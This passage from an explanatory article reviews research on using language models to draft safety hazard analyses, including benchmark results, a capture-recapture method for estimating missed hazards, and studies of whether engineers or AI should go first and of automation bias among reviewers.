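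Other early results were mixed. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried ChatGPT on an emergency brake for cars and on a system that manages electricity demand. They concluded that it was too unreliable to work without people, but that it might outperform human experts in a carefully designed process. In an example from MIT's *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), ChatGPT analysed a satellite and listed component failures as hazards. This was a basic error, because a hazard in STPA is a state of the whole satellite, yet ChatGPT wrote that it followed the method's guidelines. Siddique cites a 2024 study by Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed.

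*Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) used later models and still found weaknesses when ChatGPT and Gemini carried out STPA and a related method on their own. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest warning against judging quality by similarity to expert work. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, each produced a HAZOP worksheet from the same diagram of an industrial process, and the researchers compared these worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four scored above 86 percent for similarity, but only 19 to 37 percent of their scenarios were valid.

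These two results are compatible because HAZOP worksheets use a limited vocabulary. Two rows about the same valve will share most of their words even if one describes something that can't happen. A company that saw only the similarity score might conclude that the software was nearly as good as its engineers, when at best about two out of three scenarios were wrong.

Lee and colleagues also found that the suggested safeguards leaned heavily towards procedures, which people must remember to follow. For the care robot, such a worksheet might recommend telling the owner to stand still during a lift, although an arm that doesn't let go would be a better safeguard.

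Bloomfield's test of 285 safety claims had a different measurement problem. He found that translation into logic lost or changed the meaning of about 13 percent of the claims, but the true error rate may be higher. He checked for errors by having the model translate each logical statement back into English and comparing the result with the original. This exposed large losses, such as a missing clause about what was "necessary to support safe operations", but it works less well when the original is vague. One claim was only a heading, "Threat assessment by system architecture", so the model had to add a verb. If it had chosen "is adequate" where the author meant "is performed", the translation back into English would have repeated "is adequate", and comparing it with the heading would not have revealed the error.

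There is less evidence on the newest models. Siddique cites a 2026 benchmark by Dokas in which results varied considerably between categories of hazard. A model with a good average could therefore still be weak in one category, which for the care robot might be the behaviour of people with dementia.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built an STPA tool and ran it with models from five vendors, which listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. For every command that one part of a system can give another, the tool creates four slots, one for each way a command can be unsafe in STPA, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. "Release the person", for example, gets a slot for releasing too early. This is a good safeguard against overlooking one of the four ways, but the model itself writes the list of commands. If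 "release the person" isn't on that list, the tool creates no slots for it and the table still looks complete.

Tetteh and colleagues also had their tool analyse its own design, to see how many of 29 safety principles for such tools would appear in the analysis. A pair of models that included Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 26, and a weaker pair recovered 15, so better models evidently find more. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and nobody knows that when analysing a new robot.

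### What NASA's reviewers looked for

People in aviation are interested in the same savings. A roadmap from the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States, suggests that AI could generate documents for existing certification processes. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for the science behind such proposals. They found 14 works on using language models to write safety arguments, find reasons to doubt them (defeaters) or translate them into formal logic. Only eight described a test of whether this worked.

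In four works, researchers gave a model a quiz. They asked, for example, how many kinds of element a diagram notation has and whether one element can have several others below it. The answers are in manuals on the internet, and answering correctly doesn't show that a model can write a good argument.

Six works tested whether a model could reproduce what people had written. One took 58 propositions from an argument about the Large Hadron Collider and asked a model what might defeat them. The people who marked the answers found that the model had fully identified more than half of the known defeaters. But the examples in such tests came from papers published before the models' training cutoff, so the models might have been repeating their training data. The examples were also small academic ones that barely touch the several long standards a real aircraft has to satisfy.

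The remaining kind of test compared models or prompts with each other. This can identify the best candidate, but that candidate may still not be good enough.

Graydon and Lehman looked for evidence that language models have an ability that carries over to full safety arguments, in any field, and found none. They concluded that these tools remain experimental and pointed out that nobody had compared them with cheaper forms of help. If a model is useful because it has learned common defeaters, a printed checklist of them might serve an engineer just as well.

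They also doubted the savings, because they think the hard part of the work is thinking and don't believe it can be automated. "How much can you save by automating away some typing?" they asked. The estimate from Idaho, a saving of about half the time, suggests that typing can be a large share of the work, at least for a chapter that mainly describes a plant.

The review covers work up to early 2025, and a lack of evidence that models can do something doesn't prove that they can't. But more recent research hasn't supplied that evidence. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) examined 90 papers on language models in safety engineering, published between 2023 and 2026. Of these, 26 discussed ideas without fully building anything. The papers that tested prompts repeatedly reported missed rare hazards, generic or duplicate entries and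 weak remedies. Many studies still used small or public examples that might have been in the models' training data.

### Why completeness is hard to test

Better experiments would help, but Siddique argues that part of the difficulty lies in safety engineering itself. An answer key is hard to write because severity depends on the setting, nobody can prove a list of hazards complete, and experts disagree.

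An answer key that marks a "low" rating for the unexpected arm movement as wrong is correct for the home of someone with dementia but not for a factory cell. The testers would have to specify the setting in detail and write another key for each new setting.

An incomplete answer key distorts the score in two ways. If the experts who wrote the key missed a hazard, an AI draft that also misses it loses no marks. A draft that includes the hazard may lose marks, because the assessors can't find it in the key and treat it as made up.

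When engineers disagree about the hazards, an AI draft's score depends on whose list the testers use as the answer key. Suppose two engineers each list 30 hazards for the care robot and have 20 in common. If an AI draft contained 24 of the first engineer's hazards and 18 of the second's, it would score 80 percent against the first list and 60 percent against the second.

Companies could learn a good deal from accident records, but Siddique notes that liability and trade secrets usually keep outsiders from seeing them. Finished analyses are also hard to get. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes workflows that can generate about 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes. Liang and Sin did not validate the rows directly against industrial studies because so few reference studies are available.

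A company needs to know whether an AI-written safety analysis misses more hazards, or worse ones, than its engineers do, and it can measure that. Siddique concludes that nobody can rigorously benchmark AI-written safety analysis, and that better tools won't change this. That seems right if the benchmark is whether an analysis contains every hazard that exists, but a company rarely needs to know that.

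### Estimating what both lists missed

The number of undiscovered hazards can also be estimated with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish in a pond, tag them and put them back, then later make a second catch and see how many of those fish have tags. If most of them do, the first catch probably included most of the fish in the pond.

Suppose two chatbots each list 40 hazards and 23 of these appear on both lists. The first list is the tagged fish, and it contains 23 of the 40 hazards on the second list, or 57.5 percent. If the second list is a fair sample of all the hazards, the first list also contains about 57.5 percent of the total. With n1 and n2 for the lengths of the two lists and m for the number of shared items, the estimated total is:

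N = n1 × n2 / m = 40 × 40 / 23 ≈ 70

The two lists together contain 57 different hazards, so about 13 would still be missing.

Bloomfield tried this with the defeaters that ChatGPT and Gemini had suggested. The lists of about 40 gave an estimate of around 70, and the top 20 from each gave around 30. He called the figures "not meaningful", though he thought they hinted at a possible approach. The chatbots missed the defeater he considered most important, although they found the general class it belonged to.

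The formula works only if the lists are independent, meaning that a hazard on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Two models trained on similar text will tend to list the same hazards and omit the same ones, which makes m too large and therefore N too small. If a hazard on the first list is k times as likely as the average hazard to be on the second, m will be k times too large on average, and the estimate will be the true total divided by k.

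Here is what could happen if the care robot really had 100 hazards and each model listed 40 of them:

| What happens | Shared items | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| The lists are independent | 16 | 100 |
| Similar training makes the lists overlap more | 23 | 70 |
| Both models are blind to the same 50 hazards and each finds 40 of the other 50 independently | 32 | 50 |
| The lists are independent, but the person comparing them recognises only 10 of the 16 matches | 10 | 160 |

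In the second row, k is 23 divided by 16, or about 1.4. The company would think that 13 hazards were still missing when the real number was 43. It couldn't detect the error from the two lists, because it would also expect 23 shared items if there were 70 hazards and the lists were independent. In the third row, the formula counts only the hazards that the models can find.

The last row shows an error in the other direction, which is a practical problem because two models seldom use the same words. Tetteh and colleagues found that the match rate was 43 to 61 percentage points lower when they matched items by shared words than when they compared meaning. Invalid entries can also push the estimate up, because they lengthen the lists without always adding matches, so someone has to remove them first.

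An AI's list and a list by carers who haven't seen it would probably differ more than the lists of two chatbots. But both would include the obvious hazards, which again makes the estimated total too low. The method can still show the company that it should keep looking, if the estimate is far above the number of hazards it has found and the matching is sound. The company learns very little from an estimate close to that number.

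### A test the company could run

A more useful test would compare the AI with the company's own engineers. Gangopadhyay and colleagues recommend using new or unpublished cases, so that the answers can't have been in a model's training data, together with reference analyses by experts. The care robot's company might choose an older lifting aid that it never described publicly but has accident records for. One team of engineers would analyse the lifting aid without AI, a second would use a checklist of common hazards, and the AI would produce its own analysis. Neither the teams nor the AI would have access to the accident records or each other's work.

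Somebody would then mix the hazards and remove any sign of where they came from. A panel of engineers, carers and users would decide which hazards are valid and how serious each would be in one specified home. This avoids the main unfairness of an answer key, because the AI gets credit for real hazards that the engineers missed. The accident records are a further check, because they may contain hazards that all three analyses missed.

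The panel should report serious omissions separately instead of averaging them with the other results. A draft that lists 50 valid hazards but leaves out the fall from a half-standing position is worse than one that lists 40 and includes it. The company should also run the software several times, since the same prompt can give different results, and repeat the test when it changes the model or its settings. The count of hours should include time spent writing the instructions and checking the draft.

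Some researchers have made similar comparisons. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in the Development of Safety Concepts*, Seldon (2025) compared AI-written hazard analyses and requirements with those of experienced engineers and concluded that the models could assist experts but not replace them. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) asked system experts to judge the coverage and accuracy of an AI-assisted analysis of a portable water production system.

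Such a test would measure only the AI's draft. In practice an engineer will correct the draft, and the final quality also depends on whether the engineer or the AI goes first and how carefully people check.

### The call for a ban

Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf set out objections to using generative AI in nuclear licensing in a 2025 publication for the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation. Some opponents of its use have called for a ban.

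The Idaho trials give opponents some good evidence. Many reactors have a boric acid system, so it looks normal in a description of a nuclear plant. A reviewer who knows this particular design will see the mistake, but a reviewer who relies on general knowledge of reactors may miss it. Opponents can also reasonably say that anyone who wants to change a safety process should first show that the new one is at least as good, and so far nobody has shown this for AI-written hazard analysis.

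The developers reply that experts remain in charge. The Department of Energy describes its approach as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate", and it wants experts to spend less time drafting and more time refining and reviewing. Mandelli and colleagues accept that no system can guarantee that a model won't write unsupported text, but they argue that software that marks its gaps is easier to defend than software presented as error-free. Developers also point to how much work the current process takes. According to Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, the regulator's review of an application by the reactor company NuScale took more than 250,000 staff hours and covered about two million pages.

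This reply is convincing for work like Gordian's, where a reviewer can compare each statement in the new chapter with its source document. It is much weaker for hazard analysis, where the worst mistake may be a missing row, which a reviewer can't check against a source. Graydon and Lehman add that supervising a model's output differs from writing an argument, and that nobody yet knows how well people supervise such output.

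This evidence doesn't justify a complete ban, which would also stop software from reformatting an analysis that people have already done and can check line by line. A narrower rule would be better, such as one that lets regulators accept AI drafts if every claim can be traced to a source that a person has examined, but doesn't let them treat an AI's list of hazards as evidence that no hazards are missing.

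## Choosing whether the engineer or the AI goes first

A company whose software drafts hazard tables has to decide whether its engineers read the draft before or after searching for hazards themselves. Usually the AI goes first. Tetteh and colleagues describe how researchers now run STPA through language models: "the model supplies breadth and recall, the engineer supplies judgement". Starting with the AI saves time because the engineer begins with a full table instead of an empty one.

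Siddique argues that it can also produce a worse analysis than the engineer would have written alone. The "competence shadow" in the paper's title is the part of the problem that engineers stop thinking about after reading the AI's analysis. Siddique models this effect mathematically to compare four ways of working. The model clarifies what the choice depends on, but one of its published figures is wrong, and others compare unequal teams or schedules.

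### Siddique's four structures

A collaboration structure is the order in which people and AI work on an analysis and what each sees of the other's work. For the care robot's hazard table, the four structures would look like this:

- AI first ("serial dependency" in the paper): the AI drafts the table, and an engineer reviews it and adds what is missing.
- Separate work ("independent analysis"): engineers and the AI each make a list without seeing the others' lists. Another analyst then merges the lists, removes duplicates and settles conflicts.
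- Clerical AI ("tool augmentation"): engineers do the whole analysis, while the AI formats the table, fills in templates and checks references to standards.
- Engineer first ("human-initiated exploration"): an engineer finishes an analysis without AI, the AI then looks for gaps, and the engineer decides which suggestions to accept. Siddique cites a tool by Shentu and Trapp that works in this way, suggesting further causes for a fault tree that an engineer is building.

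The model includes four effects on an engineer who reads an AI draft first. Siddique gives each effect a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means the effect is absent.

| Effect | Example from the care robot | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowed scope | The draft is about sensors and motors, so the engineer doesn't think about a frightened owner | s = 0.8 (80 percent of possible failures stay in view) |
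| Effort spent on verification | The engineer spends most of the review checking the rows that are there | v = 0.3 (30 percent of the effort is left for searching) |
| Self-doubt | The engineer thinks of a new hazard but drops it, because the AI would surely have listed it | c = 0.7 (the engineer keeps 70 percent of such hazards) |
| Less time | The manager allows three days instead of five | t = 0.6 |

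Let H be the share of all hazards that an engineer finds alone in the normal time, and A the share that the AI finds. If the AI goes first and one engineer reviews its draft, the final table contains this share of the hazards:

Q = A + (1 − A) × s × v × c × t × H

In Siddique's example, H is 85 percent and A is 65 percent. If the care robot has 100 hazards, the AI lists 65. An engineer who found the usual 85 percent of the other 35 would add about 30, for a total of 95. Narrowed scope, effort spent on checking, self-doubt and the shorter schedule successively reduce that total to 89, 72, 70 and 68. The engineer therefore adds only three hazards to the AI's 65, but would have found 85 working alone.

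For separate work, the formula is:

Q = 1 − r × b − (1 − r) × (1 − H)^k × (1 − A)

Here k is the number of engineers, and r × b is the share of hazards that everyone misses because they share blind spots. Siddique sets r at 0.3 and b at 0.4, so everyone misses 12 of the 100 hazards. With three engineers, the result is 88 percent.

With a clerical AI, the result is the engineer's own, less a small loss:

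Q = H × (1 − e × d)

The loss occurs when a task that looked clerical turns out to involve analysis. For example, software that removes duplicate rows might merge "robot withdraws its arms too early" with "robot withdraws its arms when the person shifts their weight" and lose one of the two causes. Siddique puts the probability of such a slip (e) at 3 percent and the share of hazards it affects (d) at half, which gives 84 percent. If e rises to 15 percent, the result falls to 79 percent.

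Finally, if the engineer goes first:

Q = H + (1 − H) × a × (1 − f) × A

The engineer accepts a share a of the AI's valid suggestions, which Siddique sets at 0.7. The factor f, set at 0.3, represents "reverse anchoring", in which the AI searches less widely because it has seen the engineer's list. The AI contributes about five of the 15 hazards that the engineer missed, and the final table contains 90 percent of all the hazards.

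The four results are therefore 68, 88, 84 and 90 percent, against 85 percent for an engineer working alone. Nobody has measured any of the effect sizes in safety engineering. Siddique chose values that seemed plausible given research on how people defer to machines, and expects the qualitative conclusions to hold for a wide range of values. Some of those conclusions depend more on the chosen values than Siddique expects.

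### Recomputing the figures

A company might want to use one of the results directly, namely how good an AI has to be before reviewing its draft is as good as doing the analysis without it. Siddique prints a threshold of 0.74. But with the paper's own values, s × v × c × t × H is about 0.086, so the threshold is the A that solves:

A + (1 − A) × 0.086 = 0.85

The solution is about 0.84. If the AI found 74 percent of the hazards, the final table would include only 76 percent of them, well below what the engineer finds alone. A company that relied on the printed figure could switch to AI drafts much too early.

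The 88 percent for separate work has a different problem. It is calculated with three engineers, while the other structures have one. The AI adds almost nothing to what the three find, since the formula would give 87.8 percent instead of 87.9 if the AI found no hazards at all. With a single engineer, separate work reaches 84 percent, slightly less than the engineer alone.

That comparison is unfair in the other direction, though, because only the formula for separate work deducts hazards for shared blind spots. An engineer and an AI would share blind spots whoever went first. Without the deduction, one engineer and one AI working separately would find 95 percent of the hazards. The model therefore gives no good reason to rank engineer-first work above separate work.

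Time causes the biggest distortion. Siddique writes that a shorter schedule also affects the first phase of engineer-first work, but the formula leaves this out. In the AI-first formula, an engineer with 40 percent less time finds 40 percent fewer hazards. Applying the same rule to engineer-first work means replacing H with t × H:

Q = t × H + (1 − t × H) × a × (1 − f) × A

If the company cuts the engineer's time by about 8 percent (t is about 0.92), engineer-first work finds 85 percent of the hazards, the same as an unaided engineer with a full schedule, so the whole advantage of going first disappears. With the 40 percent cut that Siddique assumes for AI-first work, engineer-first work finds 67 percent of the hazards, slightly fewer than AI-first work does.

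The 8 percent is not a safe limit for a real project. Engineers probably find the obvious hazards early, so a small cut to their search may cause fewer misses than the model predicts, but the missed hazards may be the unusual ones. The calculation shows that a company can't have the engineer go first and still make its savings by cutting the engineer's own search.

The following table compares the structures more evenly by giving each one engineer. It keeps Siddique's other values, including the deduction for blind spots in separate work.

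| Structure | As published | Normal time, AI finds 65% | 40% less time, AI finds 65% | Normal time, AI finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 85% | 85% | 51% | 85% |
| AI first | 68% | 70% | 68% | 91% |
| Separate work | 88% (three engineers) | 84% | 76% | 87% |
| Clerical AI | 84% | 84% | 50% | 84% |
| Engineer first | 90% | 90% | 67% | 92% |

With a weak AI and enough time, having the AI go first is clearly the worst choice. If time is short, it is better than having the engineer work alone, because the AI finds its 65 hazards no matter how much time the engineer has.

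The last column matters most for the future. If an AI finds 90 percent of the hazards, AI-first work finds just under 91 percent, which is better than an unaided engineer, even with the 40 percent time cut. If the AI found more than roughly 91 percent, AI-first work would also beat engineer-first work. Siddique wrote that AI-first work needs substantially more capability than current models demonstrate. But models improve quickly, and a rule that the engineer must always go first could eventually make analyses worse.

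A high total could still hide a serious weakness. In the 90 percent case with less time, the reviewing engineer adds fewer than one hazard in a hundred, so the total depends almost entirely on the AI. The model also weights every hazard equally, whether it is a fall from a half-standing position or a pinched finger. If the AI tends to miss one kind of hazard, such as those that arise from confusion or fear, the reviewer is unlikely to find them.

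Before choosing an order, a company can use a test like the one on the older lifting aid to find out whether its AI misses more hazards than its engineers do.

### Experiments on who goes first

Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers do hazard analyses under each structure. For now, the evidence comes from other kinds of work, the closest being software engineering. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) reports that help from a language model had a negative effect when 34 computer engineering students inspected requirements for flaws. The experiment tested the effect of having AI help, not the order of work.

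*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) gives enough detail to compare with the model. In the study, 29 professional developers reviewed small programs in which the researchers had planted defects. They did some reviews from scratch and started others from a review written by ChatGPT, which identified 42 percent of the planted defects on average. The final reviews identified a median of 50 percent of the defects, whether or not the developers started from the AI's review. Those who did mostly commented on the lines it had already picked out, and they didn't save any time.

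If these developers had searched for the remaining defects as well as they did without AI, and if the AI's misses had been unrelated to their own, they would have found about 71 percent. Siddique's values for narrowed scope, checking and self-doubt, with no cut in time, predict 47 percent, which is much closer to the observed 50 percent. The comparison is rough because it compares an average with a median, and the developers may simply have found the same easy defects as ChatGPT. Still, the result is some evidence that reading a draft first can cancel most of the benefit of a second reviewer.

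In a third condition, the developers started from a review that listed every planted defect. The researchers had written this review but presented it as the AI's. The developers' final reviews usually listed all the defects too. This fits the last column of the table, since going second does little harm to the result when the draft is nearly complete. But the developers had no way to know which kind of draft they had, and they were about equally confident in all three conditions.

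Medical researchers have compared the two orders, with mixed results. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians diagnosed best when they saw the AI's advice after making an initial diagnosis, second best when they had it from the start, and worst without it. Those who diagnosed first studied the clinical information more thoroughly, were better at telling correct advice from incorrect, and benefited more when good advice contradicted them.

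*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found no advantage in having the person answer first. The study randomly assigned 70 physicians to consult a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after answering questions about difficult cases. Physicians who consulted the AI first scored 85 percent. Those who answered first scored 75 percent on their own and 82 percent after consulting it. The difference between 85 and 82 percent could be due to chance. The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that affect a patient most directly.

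This may be because the AI was better at the task than the physicians. It scored 87 percent on its own, while in Siddique's example the AI is 20 points worse than the engineer. Siddique's model also favours AI-first work once the AI is good enough, so the trial doesn't contradict it on which order is better. But the model's AI-first formula can't give a result below the AI's own score, because it assumes that people keep everything the AI gets right. The physicians didn't beat the AI in either order, so some of them probably rejected good advice.

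A study of X-rays shows why a better AI may not lead to much better decisions. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image, and eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing the assessment. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71 percent of the time and the second group 65 percent. Agreeing more often helped the first group when the AI was right and hurt it when the AI was wrong, so the two groups were almost equally accurate, at 91 and 90 percent. The AI alone was 94 percent accurate.

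The order mattered less for findings that needed immediate care. Radiologists in the first group reported 67 percent of the critical findings that the AI flagged, against 65 percent in the second group. For the other findings, the figures were 76 and 65 percent. Perhaps the radiologists looked harder when more was at stake. Safety engineers may also look harder at a hazard that everyone recognises as severe, but that wouldn't help with a hazard that is missing from the table.

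Making a provisional diagnosis didn't lengthen the work, which surprised the researchers. However, once radiologists had committed to a diagnosis, they revised only 5 percent of those the AI disagreed with. If engineers are as stubborn, the value of 0.7 for accepting the AI's suggestions is far too high. With a value of 0.05, engineer-first work would find 85.3 percent of the hazards, almost the same as with no AI.

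The physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues were more flexible. After the AI's second opinion, their score on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Unlike the radiologists, they received a written summary of where their reasoning agreed and disagreed with the AI's. They then had to revise or confirm their answers. A safety team can copy this by requiring engineers to answer each AI suggestion in writing.

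Some experts may still resist. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 experienced specialists in rehabilitation medicine, warns that advice arriving after a judgement makes contradictions more obvious and can threaten the professional identity of experts, particularly senior ones. An engineer with thirty years of experience might dismiss the scenario "owner grabs the robot's arm in panic" because it came from software.

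Going first also doesn't protect a person's judgement from an AI error they see afterwards. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 laypeople judged from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. The supposed AI gave the wrong assessment in one of three cases. Of those who judged this case before seeing the assessment, 66 percent got it right, against 37 percent of those who saw the assessment first. But when the first group then saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change their judgement, only 43 percent were right, which was not reliably better than the other group's 34 percent at the same step. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases had a similar outcome.

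In a hazard analysis, the company can avoid this loss by keeping the engineer's original answers. This is easy for a list of hazards, because the AI's suggestions can only add rows. Severity ratings are more vulnerable, because an engineer can change their original "critical" to the AI's "low", and the final table won't show the change. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third party should examine disagreements between the person and the AI.

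### When the AI has seen the engineer's list

When the engineer goes first, the engineer's answer may also influence the AI's. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. Across 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's own analysis in 3 percent of those where the AI went first and 48 percent of those where it had received the physician's answers. A physician may mistake such agreement for independent confirmation.

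Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how AI models' answers change when they see notes from a person who is wrong. They gave 21 versions of eight newer and older models 61 published medical cases, with or without notes from an imaginary clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis. With these notes, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was almost 30 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro was hardly affected.

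GPT-5 without extra reasoning dropped 10.4 points from 75.5 percent, a loss of about a seventh. With more reasoning, it lost between 1.7 and 4.4 points. Siddique's value for reverse anchoring, a loss of three tenths, therefore looks too high for good recent models, although naming a disease is a different task from finding gaps in a hazard table. Replacing three tenths with a seventh would raise the engineer-first result by only one percentage point.

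A more serious problem is that the AI can repeat bad advice. The clinician's notes also recommended harmful next steps, and GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting repeated 38 percent of those that could have caused severe harm. For the care robot, an AI might accept an engineer's mistaken note that "emergency stop cuts power" is a safeguard and build further rows on it. Lopez and colleagues found that explicitly telling three recent models that the clinician was uncertain recovered the accuracy lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of good ones.

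An even simpler remedy is for the company to have the AI analyse the robot twice, first from the design documents alone and then in a new session with the engineer's list. This is possible because an AI, unlike an engineer, can start again without remembering what it has read. The first run gives an independent opinion, and in the second the AI looks for gaps. This combines separate work with engineer-first work and takes little more effort than either, apart from the time needed to compare the results.

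### Information early, conclusions late

One experiment supports bringing the AI in early. In *It Depends on the Timing*, teams working on a new product made better decisions when a chatbot helped in the first half of the task than when it helped in the second half. But the chatbot gave the teams information they needed for their decision. An engineer who learns of a relevant accident only after finishing the analysis is in a similar position to the teams that got their information late.

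Before the engineer starts, the AI can collect incident reports, standards and maintenance records, as long as it doesn't propose hazards or ratings. Even a summary is risky, because its writer affects what the reader notices. *First Impressions* (2026), a consumer experiment, found that AI summaries of product reviews influenced people's ratings more when they came before the reviews than after. The reviews themselves had the same influence in either position.

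The person who goes first also has to know something about the subject. *When Should AI Follow?* (2025) used a simulation to argue that machine search adds more value after informed human judgement than before it. In a small demonstration of predicting how share prices would react to company mergers, letting an expert choose the relevant variables before the machine started worked better than giving the machine all 99 parameters. Selecting among the results afterwards couldn't fully make up for missing judgement at the start. An engineer who has never seen an elderly person get out of a chair may not produce a list worth protecting, so a carer should take part in the first search.

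### Matching the order to the activity

Siddique recommends choosing a structure for each activity instead of one for the whole project. A good way to choose is to ask which mistakes a reviewer could catch by looking at the AI's output.

The AI should go first when a reviewer can check every entry against work that people have already done, such as when moving an approved hazard table into a regulator's format or matching requirements with tests. The engineer can read the AI's draft first because these tasks don't require an independent search. The software should flag any row it merges, drops or rewords, because those changes can turn clerical work into analysis.

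If the worst mistake would be a missing entry, the engineer should go first. Hazards, their causes and defeaters all belong here. For the care robot's lifting function, the work could go like this:

1. The AI collects incident reports and other records without proposing hazards.
2. An engineer and a carer write their own list, mark the entries they are unsure about, and save a dated copy.
3. The AI makes a separate list from the description of the robot, without access to theirs.
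4. In a new session, the AI receives their list and looks for gaps.
5. The engineer accepts or rejects each suggestion and writes down why. No one removes an original entry merely because the AI didn't list it.

The company should plan as many hours for the second step as it did before it had AI. If it can't, it should have the AI and the people list hazards separately and then merge the lists. This approach did best in the table when time was short. Where a missed hazard could kill someone, a second engineer should also make a list without seeing the first engineer's. In Siddique's formula, extra engineers contributed far more than the AI did, even when the engineers shared some blind spots.

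Severity ratings need a slightly different procedure, because the danger is that a person gives up a correct answer. The engineer should record a rating and the reason for it before seeing the AI's. If the two ratings differ, a colleague who knows the setting decides between them.

The AI can also go first in a hazard analysis once a fair test has shown that it misses fewer serious hazards than the company's engineers on similar products. Keeping the engineer first would then protect the engineer's role but put the robot's users at greater risk. The company should still ask someone who hasn't read the AI's draft to look for ways the robot could kill or badly injure a person, and it should repeat the test for each new kind of product.

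The company can also replace Siddique's assumed values with its own. It could take an AI draft, remove ten hazards that it knows to be real, and have one group of engineers review the draft on the usual schedule. A second group would analyse the same product without a draft and with the normal amount of time. If the second group finds eight of the ten hazards and the reviewers find four, the draft and the schedule have halved the engineers' ability to find what is missing. Siddique's values imply a 90 percent reduction. If engineers working without a draft also find 80 percent of all hazards, AI-first work would match them once the AI found 67 percent, compared with 78 percent under Siddique's values. Ten hazards are too few for a reliable figure, so the company would need to repeat the exercise on several products before changing the order of work.

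## Checking an AI draft without deferring to it

Whichever order the company chooses, its engineers will spend much of their time judging what an AI wrote. An engineer who goes first still has to accept or reject the AI's suggestions, and one who goes second has to check a whole table. Psychologists have studied this kind of checking since the 1990s, usually by giving participants a machine that is mostly right, planting some errors in its output and counting how many the participants notice.

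### Students, pilots and false alerts

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students operate a simple flight simulator. The students followed a moving target with a joystick and had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events on the screen and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map never were.

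The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a false instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unannounced events on average, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65 percent of the false instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

The aid still raised the total number of correct responses from 84 to 89. An AI could likewise improve the care robot's hazard table on average while engineers overlook dangers they would have noticed without the AI.

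The students underrated the aid, estimating that it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. But those who felt it had taken over some of their responsibility made more errors of both kinds. An engineer can therefore know that a draft is unreliable and still not check it.

Professional pilots did much the same in more realistic simulations. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit display showed a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, and then said in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

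In *Automation Bias* (1998), part of the same research programme, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An engineer may likewise sincerely but wrongly remember seeing a test result that supports a claim. It is safer to note the page while the document is open than to fill in a checklist from memory at the end of the week.

### Clinicians with good and bad advice

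Medical researchers have run larger experiments. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital clinicians why patients in short case descriptions could not breathe properly. Without AI, the clinicians were 73 percent accurate. They then saw three cases with predictions from a standard AI model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

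The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study in which half of the clinicians also received an explanation, a heatmap showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older, and its heatmap highlighted signs of age such as low bone density instead of the lungs. This should have revealed the bias, but clinicians shown a biased model's explanations were still 9.1 points less accurate than without AI. They did slightly better than the group without explanations, but the difference could be due to chance. With the standard model and its explanations, accuracy was 4.4 points higher than without AI.

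The loss from bad advice was about four times the gain from good advice, but bad advice may be much rarer. On these figures, the clinicians would do better with AI on average if fewer than about one case in five came from the biased model.

Experienced reviewers also defer to wrong AI suggestions, though less often than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. A supposed AI product was right about the first ten and wrong about 12 of the other 40. When its suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. A real product that was wrong this often would probably not stay on the market, and the radiologists had little reason to expect so many errors.

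### Trials with language models

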